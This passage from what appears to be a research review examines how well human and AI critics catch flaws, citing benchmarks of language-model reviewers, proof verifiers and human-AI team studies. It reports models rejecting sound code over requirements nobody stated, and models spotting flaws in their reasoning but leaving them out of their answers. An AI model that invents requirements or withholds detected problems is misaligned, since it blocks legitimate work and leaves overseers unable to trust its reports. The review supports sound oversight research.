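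Mathematicians also disagree about some proofs for reasons that have little to do with overlooking errors. In Inglis and Alcock's experiment, they split 7–5, 5–7 and 6–6 on the other three arguments. One of these goes directly from "n × n is a multiple of 3" to "n is a multiple of 3". The step is correct because a prime that divides a product must divide one of its factors, but the author doesn't give this reason. All eight of Weber's mathematicians recognised the missing reason when they read the same argument. They were unsure whether a student was allowed to leave it out, and more careful checking would not have settled that.

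*On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs* (Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues, 2013) found similar disagreement among 109 mathematicians about one calculus proof. Those who accepted the proof usually kept their verdict after reading an objection other mathematicians had raised. The mathematicians may have been applying different requirements, like the editors who disagree about using the first person.

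Such disagreement may be limited to unusual proofs. Weber and Czocher (2019), in *On mathematicians' disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, asked 94 mathematicians about five arguments. According to Davies, Alcock and Jones (2021), in *What do mathematicians mean by proof?*, more than 98% accepted two textbook proofs and rejected an argument based only on examples. They were divided over a computer-assisted proof (62% accepted it) and a purely visual one (39%).

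### When flaws are rare

In most of these experiments, a large share of the work was flawed, and the reviewers of the altered medical papers saw only flawed papers. Serious flaws may be much rarer in ordinary reviewing, and experiments on visual search suggest that people are more likely to miss flaws when they are rare.

Wolfe and colleagues (2005) had people look for target objects in cluttered images. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% of the images did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Later experiments found the same effect in searches for letters, road hazards, and signs of cancer in mammograms. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies that also found it in trained professionals, namely radiologists and airport security officers.

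If reviewers behaved the same way and raised no false alarms, a review that found no flaw would divide the odds of a flaw by about 14 when half the works were flawed, but only by about three when 1% were. Reviewers could therefore look much better in an experiment where every work has an error than they would be on mostly sound work.

One explanation is that people who rarely see a target start to require stronger evidence before they report one, so they miss more targets but raise fewer false alarms. Attention also seems to matter. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tracked how often 60 people's minds wandered while they searched for targets that appeared in 10% or 50% of trials. They attribute most misses of rare targets to mind wandering.

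The effect is hard to remove. Wolfe and colleagues later tried seven changes, including having two people search together and making searchers respond more slowly. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, only adding short bursts of common targets with feedback improved the detection of rare targets, and it also increased false alarms. Paying people more for finding certain targets can help, so reviewers may do better when more is at stake. However, in *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, how often a target appeared affected performance more than the reward for finding it.

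These results may not carry over fully to reviewing documents or code. A visual search usually takes seconds, and people know what they are looking for. A reviewer may spend hours on a paper without knowing what kind of error to expect. The reviewer may also find several minor flaws, which could help them stay attentive even if serious flaws are rare.

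## Tests of AI critics on flawed and sound work

A critic that rejects everything catches every flaw, so a fair test must also include sound work. Many experiments on human reviewers left out sound work, partly because an expert can take hours to judge one paper. AI critics can judge thousands of works in a day, and in 2026 researchers tested them on flawed and sound versions of the same work.

### Hardware code in matched pairs

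*RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) tested 12 language models as reviewers of hardware code. Such code describes circuits in languages such as Verilog, and a module is one block of it. The benchmark has 114 pairs of short modules. Both modules in a pair are meant to meet the same written specification, but only one passes its tests in a simulator. In 97 pairs, a language model wrote the faulty module while trying to meet the specification, and engineers inserted the fault by hand in the other 17. The reviewer sees the specification and one module, can't run anything, and answers "correct" or "buggy" with a short reason.

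Each model judged all 228 modules. Together they rejected 325 sound modules and passed 59 faulty ones.

| Reviewer | Missed-flaw rate | False-alarm rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.9% | 5.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.6% | 11.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.0% | 13.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.5% | 28.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.8% | 58.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26.3% | 41.2% |
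| All 12 models | 4.3% | 23.8% |

Llama 3.3 70B made 30 of the 59 misses, and the other 11 models missed only 2.3% of the faulty modules. With and without extended reasoning, the most accurate reviewer, Claude Haiku 5.5, passed seven faulty modules but rejected only four sound ones. Mahmud's conclusion that AI reviewers rarely miss bugs but often reject correct code therefore applies mainly to the less accurate models.

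How informative a verdict is depends on how often the critic flags buggy code and how often it flags correct code. Under the rule for clean reviews, a "correct" verdict divides the odds of a bug by about 23 if it comes from GPT-4.1 and by 28 if it comes from Haiku. A "buggy" verdict multiplies the odds by 55 if it comes from Haiku, but by only 1.7 if it comes from GPT-4.1. GPT-4.1 rejects so much code that its rejections are almost uninformative, though its approvals are useful evidence. The factors of 23, 28 and 55 are rough because each depends on four errors or fewer.

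The totals seem to support claim (b), that it is easier to show that bad work is bad than that good work is good. But the two rates also depend on how suspicious a reviewer is, and Mahmud's prompt encouraged suspicion with the instruction "Do not assume that syntactically valid code is functionally correct."

In the main test, the models gave a verdict first and then a reason. When Mahmud instead asked them to trace the code step by step and give the verdict last, GPT-4.1's false-alarm rate fell from 59% to 19%, but its missed-flaw rate rose from 2% to 9%. It became more lenient but more accurate overall. The false-alarm rate of Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google, fell from 39% to 16%, and it missed no more bugs than before.

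Many of the original false alarms therefore came from models that gave a verdict before working through the code. In 15 responses, the model gave one verdict and then reached the opposite one in its reasoning. Asking for a careful trace after the verdict did not help. Asking a model five times and taking the majority verdict did not help either, because at least 93% of modules got the same verdict all five times.

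### Requirements that nobody stated

Claim (c), that a critic can work without a full specification, holds only if the critic's conditions are real requirements. Mahmud found that models often invented requirements about timing, resets or coding style that were not in the specification. Of 86 false alarms from five models, 30 involved timing, resets or waveforms, the category closest to these invented requirements. A model that invents a requirement may describe the code accurately but wrongly call it faulty.

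Other false alarms came from mistakes about Verilog. One sound module shifts a 4-bit number left and stores the result in 8 bits. Verilog widens the calculation to match the 8-bit destination, so no bits are lost. Gemini 3.8 Flash rejected the module with 98% confidence, on the mistaken grounds that the result would be cut to 4 bits.

Asking the critic for a witness would help with the second kind of mistake. Gemini could not have supplied an input on which the shifted number came out wrong, because no such input exists. A witness would help less with an invented requirement. If a critic insists that the output should arrive one clock cycle earlier, a simulation can confirm when it arrives, but someone still has to read the specification to see whether the timing matters.

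The benchmark also labels a module sound if it passes its tests, which only partly specify correct behavior. All 12 models correctly rejected one module labeled sound. Its output contradicts a table in the specification, but the tests don't catch this. So 12 of the 325 false alarms were correct rejections, including one of Haiku's two.

Mahmud also found six modules that had been wrongly labeled faulty. Their logic was fine, and they had failed their tests only because of how the simulator handles timing and starting values. These six accounted for 59 of the 118 misses in the original set of 120 pairs, and Mahmud removed them before calculating the main results.

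### Real bugs and synthetic ones

Experiments with planted errors don't show whether reviewers find real errors equally often. Mahmud compared a real bug with a synthetic one for 42 of the designs, making each synthetic bug with a single small change, such as swapping an operator. The 12 models missed 28 of 504 real bugs (5.6%) and 9 of 504 synthetic ones (1.8%). Without Llama, the other 11 missed 19 of 462 real bugs and 5 of 462 synthetic ones.

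Mahmud suggests that a language model's own bugs are harder to spot than a swapped operator because they are in code that the model generated to look right. The 504 judgements cover only 42 real bugs, each reviewed 12 times, so a few unusually hard bugs could account for much of the difference. Still, ten of the 12 models missed more real bugs than synthetic ones. A critic tested only on synthetic bugs is therefore likely to miss more in practice than it did in testing.

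### Correct verdicts with wrong reasons

A model that rejects most code will reject most faulty code, whether or not it has identified the defect. Mahmud therefore examined the reasons given for all 1,309 correct rejections. Two models compared each reason with the known defect, a third settled disagreements, and a person checked every reason the models labelled false.

The reviewers named the real defect in 1,234 cases, or 94%. Most of their other explanations made false technical claims or were too vague to assess. Counting only the 1,234 as catches raises the missed-flaw rate across all models from 4.3% to 9.8%. Llama called 74% of the faulty modules buggy but correctly explained only 41%.

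GPT-4.1 rejected 179 modules, some sound and some faulty, and identified a real defect in 103 of them. A developer who followed up all its critiques would find that about four in ten did not identify a real defect. Haiku without extended reasoning rejected 112 modules and identified a real defect in 110.

A critic can also mislead a judge by rejecting flawed work for the wrong reason. One specification required a circuit to change state only when its clock ticked, but the faulty module could reset at any moment. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 both rejected the module, but they objected to a legal piece of syntax and never mentioned the reset. A judge who checked either critique would have dismissed it and might then have approved the faulty module.

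Each model that assessed the reasons rated explanations from its own developer's models more favourably, by up to nine percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4.6. However, the human check confirmed the most serious label, "false", for 48 of the 50 reasons that had received it.

### When nobody asks for criticism

The opposite pattern appears in a test where the models' main job was to be helpful. *RPCBench* (Chen, Wu and Chang, 2026) gave 11 models requests for recommendations, along with information about the user and the available items. Each request contained a planted flaw, but the models had no instructions to look for it. For example, a user says a restaurant is closed on Sundays and asks for alternatives, although the information provided shows that it opens at 7 a.m.

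As a control, the researchers paired each of 400 flawed requests with a nearly identical sound one. The 11 models wrongly reported a problem in 24 of 4,400 responses to sound requests, a false-alarm rate of 0.55%. They failed to point out the flaw in 2,224 of 4,400 responses to flawed requests, a missed-flaw rate of 50.5%. A response that raised no problem therefore only about halved the odds that the request was flawed.

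Two of the same models also reviewed the hardware code. Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed 2.6% of the faulty modules but 42% of the flawed requests in the full set of 4,623. Gemini 3.1 Pro missed 0.9% and 40%. So the same model can over-reject on one task and under-report on another. The instructions probably explain part of the difference, but the tasks also differ in other ways, and neither study tested its models both with and without an instruction to look for problems.

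Seven of the models produced reasoning that the researchers could read, which gave 31,172 responses in which to compare the reasoning with the final answer. The published rates imply that the reasoning identified the flaw in about 79% of cases, but the answer mentioned it in only about 58%. For these models, roughly half of the flaws missing from the answers had been identified in the reasoning, so a review that reports no flaw does not show that the critic found none.

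The models were worst at noticing missing information, which they pointed out only 10% of the time, much as they struggled with omissions from answer keys. They did better with contradictions (63%) and with requests that depended on information they didn't have (77%).

The 10% figure may be too harsh. In one example, a user wants a weight bench that will support "my weight and the plates I'm using" but gives no number. One bench has a documented limit of 600 pounds, and the other has no stated limit. The benchmark requires the model to point out that the request is incomplete, but many shoppers would be happy with a recommendation for the 600-pound bench. In this case, the test may impose a requirement that the user did not have.

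### Checking one alleged error at a time

Claim (a), that checking a flaw is easier than finding it, suggests dividing the critic's job in two. Nie and colleagues did this with OSVerify, a method for filtering AI-written proofs before experts read them. Valid solutions to hard problems are rare, so they first set a limit on the false-alarm rate and then tried to get the missed-flaw rate as low as possible. The method works as follows:

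1. A model splits the proof into two parts, and each part into two again, unless a part is already simple. With the whole proof, this gives up to seven pieces.
2. For each piece, a *proposer* lists possible errors. It can still see the whole proof, so that it doesn't object to something explained elsewhere.
3. A *validator* receives one alleged error at a time and decides whether it is imaginary, real but minor, or serious enough to invalidate the proof. It does this 16 times for each alleged error.
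4. The proof's score is the highest share of "serious" votes that any alleged error received. If nobody proposed an error, the score is zero.
5. The method rejects the proof if the score reaches a chosen threshold.

One confirmed error is enough to reject a proof, just as one wrongly sorted list is enough to reject a sorting program. A single false alarm from the validator can therefore cause a sound proof to be rejected. If the validator wrongly confirmed 1% of the errors alleged in sound proofs, independently, a sound proof with ten alleged errors would be rejected about 10% of the time. A proposer that searches more widely therefore needs a strict validator.

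Nie and colleagues compared the two kinds of judgement using gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model from 2025. They report AUROC, the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen bad item a higher rejection score than a randomly chosen good one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. On 94 solutions to research-level problems, the model scored 0.68 when judging whole proofs and 0.90 when judging single alleged errors.

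This fits claim (a), but the two results are not directly comparable. People labelled the whole proofs as valid or invalid, while another model, GPT-6 Astra, decided which alleged errors were serious. If the two models tend to make the same mistakes, the 0.90 is too high. Some alleged errors may also be obviously imaginary, and ruling those out takes less skill than judging a long proof.

The test of the whole method is fairer, because it judges complete proofs against the same labels as the alternative, in which the model votes 16 times on the whole proof. These are the missed-flaw rates for gpt-oss-120b when the false-alarm rate could be at most 5%:

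| Proofs | Voting on the whole proof | OSVerify | OSVerify with a trained validator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Putnam100, from a university competition | 61.6% | 29.6% | 10.4% |
| Hard2Verify, competition-level | 30.8% | 15.3% | 16.8% |
| FirstProof-Eval, research-level | 64.1% | 42.0% | 37.7% |

GPT-5 mini, the other model tested, improved less on all three sets. Nie and colleagues chose weak models to simulate a future in which the problems are too hard for the verifier.

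OSVerify makes many more calls than 16 votes require, so the table does not separate the benefit of claim (a) from the benefit of extra computing. But raising the number of votes from 16 to 64 did not lower gpt-oss-120b's missed-flaw rate on the university or research-level proofs. OSVerify also did better when both methods used about the same amount of text.

Finding errors remained difficult. On Hard2Verify, training the validator brought no improvement because the untrained validator already confirmed nearly all the serious errors that the proposer had found. In most of the flawed proofs that still passed, the proposer had found no serious error. Replacing the proposer with a system that rewrites proofs as self-contained blocks and checks each block lowered the missed-flaw rate to 5.6%. Claim (a) makes alleged errors easier to check but doesn't help find the errors that a proposer misses.

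The results at the 5% limit also use a favourable threshold, because the researchers chose it using the test proofs themselves. For the university competition, they repeated the test with a threshold chosen from 100 other valid solutions. OSVerify then rejected 2 of 50 valid proofs and missed 13 of 58 flawed ones, so the result held up. They did not report such a test for the research-level proofs. Only 35 of those proofs are valid, so a verifier can reject at most one and stay within the 5% limit. A verifier that rejects one of 35 valid proofs could have a true false-alarm rate as high as 13%.

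The formula for the number of candidates an expert reads per valid one shows what these rates would mean in use. Suppose 5% of candidate proofs are valid and the verifier rejects 5% of those. With a missed-flaw rate of m, the number is

1 + 20m.

An expert with no verifier would read 20 proofs for each valid one. At the missed-flaw rates for research-level proofs, voting would reduce this to about 13.8, OSVerify to 9.4, and the trained version to 8.5. The last two would save the expert more than half of the reading, but most of the proofs they read would still be wrong.

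These results are evidence against a broad reading of claim (b). Each flawed research-level proof contained something that showed it was invalid, yet the verifiers accepted about 40% of them. Even when a short demonstration that a proof is wrong exists, it may be hard to find.

### Treating unrefuted answers as correct

If nobody can confirm that an answer is right, one option is to accept it until someone shows that it is wrong. Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, turn this into a definition. Take a set of critics and a verifier, which can be a person or a model, with a limited budget of time or effort. For a question q, an answer a and a witness w, the verifier returns

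Check(w; q, a) = upheld, rejected or unresolved.

An answer is *critique-resilient* if no critic produces a witness that the verifier upholds within the budget. The definition assumes that the verifier never upholds an invalid witness, and that wrong answers have witnesses that someone can check using only a small part of the answer.

Critics may allege that an answer contains a specific error, or they may allege *obscurity*, meaning that the answer leaves out so much that nobody could check it within the budget. The obscurity complaint applies the reply to Wentworth that a reviewer can send back whatever is hard to check. It will also cause some correct answers to fail. Critics can also object to the question, for example because it is ambiguous, and the question is then dropped.

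Whether an answer is critique-resilient depends on the critics, the verifier and the budget. In this report's terms, Marro and colleagues define correctness as a clean review, but they state that surviving criticism does not establish that an answer is correct, and that stronger critics might find errors the earlier ones missed.

One test in mathematics used eight models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2. Each model wrote one question in each of 44 areas and answered it. A question was kept only if that answer survived criticism from all the other models, which left 271 of 352 questions. The other models then answered each remaining question, and the model that wrote it criticised their answers.

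If the author objected, the two models could debate the objection for up to five turns each. The six remaining models then voted on it. If the six disagreed, people with advanced degrees in mathematics or computer science decided, using any tools they liked, including language models. This took them about 90 hours.

In the second stage, the question's author is the only critic, and an answer survives if that critic fails to refute it. A review that finds no flaws counts equally towards calling the answer critique-resilient whether it comes from GPT-3.5 or GPT-5.2, even though GPT-5.2 is probably much better at finding flaws.

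### Weak adjudicators and strong critics

Marro and colleagues also asked whether weak models could replace the people who decided disputed objections. They report that all the models, including GPT-3.5, agreed consistently with the human verdicts. When model verdicts replaced human ones, the ranking of the eight models hardly changed, with rank correlations between 0.98 and 1.

This supports claim (a), since GPT-3.5 could judge objections about mathematics that it could not do itself. The stable ranking is weaker evidence than the agreement on individual objections, because an adjudicator could make many mistakes without changing the order of models that differ so much in ability. Their scores on the 2025 AIME, a school mathematics competition, ranged from 6% to 96%.

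The adjudicators could also draw on the debate, in which the answerer had sometimes already admitted the error. In one published example, an answer confused two ways of measuring the size of a mathematical operator. The critic pointed this out and the answerer conceded. Five judges upheld the objection, but GPT-3.5 wrote that the critique was valid and then voted for the answerer. High overall agreement is compatible with such mistakes, which can happen even when the answerer has conceded the error.

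### Is catching errors easier than avoiding them?

From a further analysis, Marro and colleagues draw the stronger conclusion that catching errors is substantially easier than avoiding them. The analysis treated GPT-5.4's verdicts as correct. By that standard, the share of answers that were right ranged from 16% for GPT-3.5, the weakest model, to 99% for the strongest. But GPT-5.4 agreed with between 88% and 96% of each model's verdicts on critiques, including 95% of GPT-3.5's.

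The two percentages are hard to compare because someone who guesses the answer to an advanced mathematics question will almost always be wrong, while someone who guesses between two verdicts will be right about half the time. If most of the answers are sound, a critic that never objects will be right more than half the time without finding any flaws, just as a critic that rejects every proof will usually be right when valid proofs are rare. The agreement rate doesn't separate missed flaws from false alarms, so it can't show whether a critic scored well by rarely objecting.

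If GPT-5.4 overlooks the same errors as the models it assesses, their agreement will look like accuracy. The same bias could also raise the scores for answers, so its effect on the gap between the two percentages is unclear. A sample of critiques with human verdicts, split by whether the answer was flawed or sound, would test the inference much better.

The inference also differs from claims (a), (b) and (c) in that it compares evaluating work with producing it, as Leike does. Judging someone else's critique can be easy even if finding the error was hard, so high agreement on critiques would support (a) more directly than it would support the claim about catching errors.

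As a rough check on how many wrong answers survived, GPT-5.4 compared 3,779 pairs of unrefuted answers to the same question and found contradictions in 160 (4.2%). If GPT-5.4 identified these correctly, at least one answer in each of those pairs must be wrong. The contradiction rate was 14 to 18% for pairs that included an answer from GPT-3.5, but at most 0.4% for pairs from the four strongest models.

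Marro and colleagues take the low rate among strong models as a sign that fewer wrong answers survive as models improve. This is plausible, but the comparison, like other estimates based on disagreement, can't detect a wrong answer that all the models share.

### Errors in papers and expert-checked solutions

Published papers are a harder test because they are long and presumably mostly sound. Nie and colleagues cite SPOT, a 2025 benchmark on scientific papers, as evidence that AI checkers can find errors that experts confirm, but with low precision, meaning many of the errors they report are not real. Results from 2025 probably understate what current models can do, and OSVerify has since found confirmed mistakes in research papers. But calculating a false-alarm rate also requires a count of the objections that turned out to be wrong, which a list of confirmed mistakes doesn't include.

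FindTheFlaws, a collection by Recchia and colleagues, contains sound and flawed long solutions to five sets of questions, covering medicine, mathematics, science, programming and the constructed language Lojban. Researchers can use it to measure how often critics miss flaws and how often they report flaws in sound work, including in subjects outside mathematics. In 2025, human experts still did better than the best models on some of these tasks. The models' results also varied widely between subjects, so the rate of missed flaws in hardware code or proofs may not hold for medical advice.

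Expert labels can be wrong too. The experts who checked the 200 proofs in Hard2Verify marked every step as correct in 42 of them. When Nie and colleagues re-examined the set, they found that five of the 42 were invalid, and another expert confirmed this. One of the five claimed that when a rectangle is divided into smaller rectangles, every cut must run all the way across. One wide rectangle on top of two narrow ones side by side is a counterexample, because the cut between the narrow ones stops partway. On the original labels, a critic that rejected exactly these five proofs would have had a false-alarm rate of 12%, although every rejection was right.

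## Experiments in which people judge work with an AI critic's help

Often, a person reads an AI critic's critiques and decides which to believe. The critic's usefulness then depends on how well that person tells true critiques from false ones, and on whether they keep looking for flaws the critic missed. Most experiments measure only the combined result, by comparing how many flaws one group finds with an AI's critiques and how many another group finds without them.

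### Critiques of summaries

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) ran an early experiment of this kind at OpenAI, reported in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*. They trained a language model to summarise one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting, and to criticise such summaries. In one example, the summary places a story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique points out that the setting is a video game.

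Paid labellers then listed every flaw they could find in a summary. Half of them worked alone, and the other half saw up to eight critiques from the model, which they could adopt, edit or ignore. The summaries came from the model, from people doing their best, and from people who had deliberately included a flaw that was hard to detect.

Labellers who saw the model's critiques reported about 50% more flaws than labellers working alone. They found fault with 78% of the model's summaries, compared with 54% for the unassisted labellers. Most of the flaws they reported came from the model's list, and they edited only 15% of the critiques they adopted. Many of the extra flaws were minor. Most of the model's critiques were about omissions, which a labeller can confirm by comparing the summary with the text.

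The misleading summaries help test whether labellers report more flaws only because they accept false critiques, since the writers of those summaries had recorded the intended flaw. Labellers found it 27% of the time when working alone and 45% of the time with critiques. The researchers also judged the other critiques that labellers submitted, and considered 73% valid without assistance and 71% valid with it. Assisted labellers reported more valid flaws per summary (0.96 instead of 0.62), but these figures imply that they also reported more invalid ones (about 0.39 instead of 0.23).

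The 45% measures how often people with assistance found one known flaw. It isn't a full test of reviewing, because the labellers did not have to accept or reject the summaries, and nobody had established which summaries were sound. The experiment also doesn't show how carefully labellers examined the critiques, which would require knowing how many of the model's false critiques they rejected. The task was fairly easy, taking people about ten minutes, so the results may not carry over to work that people struggle to evaluate.

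### Flaws a model can detect but not put into words

Saunders and colleagues also trained the model to predict whether a person would find any flaw in a summary. This let them compare its ability to detect flaws with its ability to describe them, by using each to choose between two summaries:

1. The model writes two summaries of the same aspect of a text.
2. To measure detection, the researchers keep the summary that the model rates as less likely to be flawed.
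3. To measure articulation, the model writes a critique of each summary, and a person judges whether the critique is valid and how severe the flaw is. The researchers keep the summary with the less severe flaw.
4. People judge the quality of the summaries kept by each method.

Selecting summaries by the models' ratings gave better results than selecting them by the models' critiques, so the models could detect flaws that they didn't describe. The gap was about the same for models of all sizes. Ratings also did better than critiques in a logic puzzle, but worse in addition and reading comprehension.

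OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) describes these as problems that models "can't or don't articulate", which covers two situations. The model may have identified a specific flaw and left it out, or it may be relying on a statistical cue. Saunders and colleagues suggest, for example, that it might recognise the writing style of a labeller whose summaries are often poor. In that case there is no specific flaw to report, although the cue may still be a good reason to doubt the summary.

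A critic that lists no flaws may therefore still rate the work as probably flawed, and its stated confidence may not reveal this. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) found that models' stated confidence mostly reflected whether an output looked plausible, even when their internal activity showed that they were working from corrupted input.

*Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) reports a similar gap in nine models. Classifiers trained on the models' internal activity detected faulty reasoning better than a classifier that read the written text (AUROC 0.20 higher). *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that when researchers insert errors into a model's reasoning, the model can recover without mentioning them. These three studies suggest that the problem Saunders and colleagues found persists in models newer than those of 2022, but they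 concern a model's own reasoning, so they don't show how often critics leave out flaws in other people's work.

### Critiques of code

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, studied a harder task, reviewing code written by ChatGPT. They trained CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family, to write critiques that people would rate highly. Contractors first inserted subtle bugs into the code and described each one, so raters would know what a good critique should mention. The contractors also tried to choose bugs that an existing AI critic missed at least once in three attempts.

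The researchers tested CriticGPT on these inserted bugs and on natural ones, which earlier raters had noticed in ChatGPT's answers. The inserted bugs were more severe on average. The natural bugs were easier for people to find, as one would expect, since somebody had already caught them. The tests included no natural bugs that everyone had overlooked.

CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than contractors did, although the contractors typically had five years of Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each critique. Raters preferred its critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time for inserted bugs and 63% of the time for natural ones. The researchers thought the contractors did worse mainly because they wrote shorter reviews, and partly because they didn't know some of the Python libraries.

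However, CriticGPT invented bugs and raised trivial objections much more often than people did. The more claims a critique made, the more likely it was to include the real bug, but also the more likely it was to include a false one. McAleese and colleagues made this trade-off adjustable by generating many possible critiques and choosing the one with the highest value of

predicted rating + λ × number of passages criticised.

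A higher λ gives more thorough critiques with more false claims. The researchers did not know which value of λ would help raters most, because finding out would have required collecting a separate set of training data for each value.

Another group of contractors started from CriticGPT's critique and could edit it. They often kept its comments unchanged or deleted them, but less often added their own. The resulting critiques were more comprehensive than those of people working alone, but not more comprehensive than CriticGPT's, and they contained fewer invented bugs than CriticGPT's. So people filtered out some false claims, as claim (a) predicts, but they seem to have found few bugs the critic had missed.

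CriticGPT also reviewed answers, mostly not involving code, that one rater had called flawless. When it reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer with the critique, and in 24% of these cases said the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate check without critiques, second raters lowered the ratings of "flawless" answers this much only 6% of the time. The comparison probably exaggerates how much the critiques improved people's judgement, because the first group included only answers in which CriticGPT had reported a problem. Some reviewers may also have accepted false critiques.

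### Do people check what the AI tells them?

A person and an AI can do better together than either does alone, even if the person never examines the AI's reasoning. Suppose someone knows the answers to 30 of 100 questions, and an AI gets 70 right, including 20 of those 30. If the person answers the 30 and copies the AI's answers to the rest, the team gets 80 right. The advantage disappears once the AI can correctly answer every question the person can.

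Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, argue that this strategy helps explain why people who could chat with a language model in a 2022 study by Samuel Bowman and colleagues answered difficult questions better than either the people or the model alone. On the general-knowledge questions, participants sent an average of 4.5 messages when they answered correctly and 5.6 when they didn't, and they did best when they sent none. This pattern is consistent with people answering what they knew and deferring on the rest, but harder questions could also have led to both longer conversations and more mistakes. The pattern did not appear in questions about long stories, which participants had no time to read in full, so the gain there needs another explanation.

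Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested reliance on AI more directly. Participants checked the accuracy of sentences written by Google's Gemini models. An AI fact-checker searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. The researchers concentrated on 280 sentences about which the fact-checker had low confidence, and showed different groups different parts of its output.

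Participants working alone were right 71.3% of the time when the AI's verdict was right and 61.5% of the time when it was wrong. Participants who saw only the search results and quotations were right 79.3% and 64.0% of the time, but the difference from working alone was not statistically significant when the AI was wrong. Participants who also saw the reasoning and verdict were right 86% of the time when the AI was right, but did significantly worse than people working alone when it was wrong.

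The quotations worked somewhat like witnesses, since people could use them without accepting the AI's conclusion. An ordinary critique gives a conclusion and reasons for it, so it is closer to the display that misled people. After the participants had gained practice, the quotations no longer made a significant difference, and the full output, including the AI's confidence, made them less accurate than they were when working alone.

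*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern with GPT-5-mini. On questions where the model had low confidence, seeing its two most likely answers and brief explanations raised people's accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%. The model alone scored 37.7%. People's accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points where the model was right, but by a statistically insignificant 5.3 points where it was wrong.

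These trials tested AI verdicts, evidence and suggested answers, not lists of flaws, so they don't overturn the gains in detection that Saunders and McAleese reported. But they make it less safe to assume that those gains come from people examining the AI's claims. People don't always defer to the AI, though. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, when the first opinion was wrong, the second reader's odds of deciding correctly were about twice as high if that opinion came from an AI rather than a person. Overall accuracy was lower when the AI read first (80.8% against 85.0%), because it raised more false alarms.

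In the largest recent trial, the machine-learning conference ICML randomly assigned some papers and reviewers either to a ban on language models or to a policy allowing limited use. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the choice of policy made almost no difference to scores, decisions or reviewers' confidence. The trial did not test AI critiques, because even the looser policy forbade reviewers to ask a model for a paper's weaknesses. In a survey afterwards, 36.5% of reviewers under that policy admitted at least one forbidden use, as did 22.5% of those under the ban.

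### When the AI misses the flaw

When an AI critic finds no flaws, people may stop looking for them. The most direct evidence comes from *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, a pilot study of lung cancer detection on chest X-rays. Without AI, radiologists missed 2.7% of abnormalities. When the AI wrongly reported no abnormality, they missed between 20.7% and 33.0%, depending on the experimental condition. When it wrongly reported an abnormality, their false-alarm rate rose from 51.4% to more than 80%.

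The harm this does depends on how often the AI is wrong. If the AI missed one abnormality in 20, its failure to flag them would cause radiologists to miss an extra 0.9 to 1.5% of all abnormalities. Correct alerts on the other 19 might outweigh that harm.

Reviewers may also neglect the parts of a work that a critic doesn't mention. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, planted 48 issues in 12 small programs and had 29 developers review them, sometimes alone and sometimes starting from a review by GPT-4. The developers kept 89% of the issues GPT-4 had raised.

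Developers found a median of 50% of the planted issues both with and without GPT-4's reviews, although the reviews already contained 42% on average. If they had kept those issues and searched as well as they did alone, they might have found around 70%, assuming that the two sets overlapped only by chance. Instead they concentrated on the places GPT-4 had mentioned, and their comments covered 371 different lines of code, compared with 484 when they worked alone. They took about as long either way, so haste doesn't explain the difference. The experiment was small, and its results are compatible with GPT-4's help having halved or doubled the odds of finding an issue.

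In a third condition, the developers received a review that listed every planted issue, and they believed an AI had written it. They usually reported all of the issues, so the number of issues developers found depended heavily on how complete the review was.

Recchia and colleagues saw people draw the wrong conclusion from finding nothing. They gave 106 freelancers 48 two-choice questions about law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban. Participants saw GPT-4's answer, which they knew was right "most of the time, but not all of the time", and then spent about 20 minutes researching each question online. Half also received research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. Participants with the research questions were right 73% of the time and those without them 74%, which was not a significant difference. Always accepting GPT-4's answer would have scored 75%.

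In both groups, research increased people's average confidence in GPT-4's answers. Their confidence rose even when the answers were wrong, though less than when they were right. Participants often explained that they had found nothing to contradict the AI. One wrote that there was "no information which specifically disputed the answer".

A search that finds nothing justifies some extra confidence. Suppose research exposes 30% of wrong answers and never casts doubt on right ones. For an AI that is right 75% of the time, confidence should then rise to 81% when the search finds nothing. But confidence should fall to zero when the search exposes an error, so average confidence in the wrong answers should drop to about 57%. In the experiment, it rose instead. Only 12 of GPT-4's answers were wrong, so a few especially misleading questions could have had a large influence. Experts also thought that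 only 39% of the research questions for these 12 answers would point a non-expert towards the truth.

In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 46% of the working developers surveyed were often concerned that relying too much on AI made reviews shallower. They had strategies for the other main problems, such as inaccurate comments, but not for this one. Tufano and colleagues suggest showing the AI's review only after the developer has submitted their own. The two separate lists of flaws could then also provide a rough capture-recapture estimate of how many flaws both had missed.

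## Experiments in which AI systems argue before a judge

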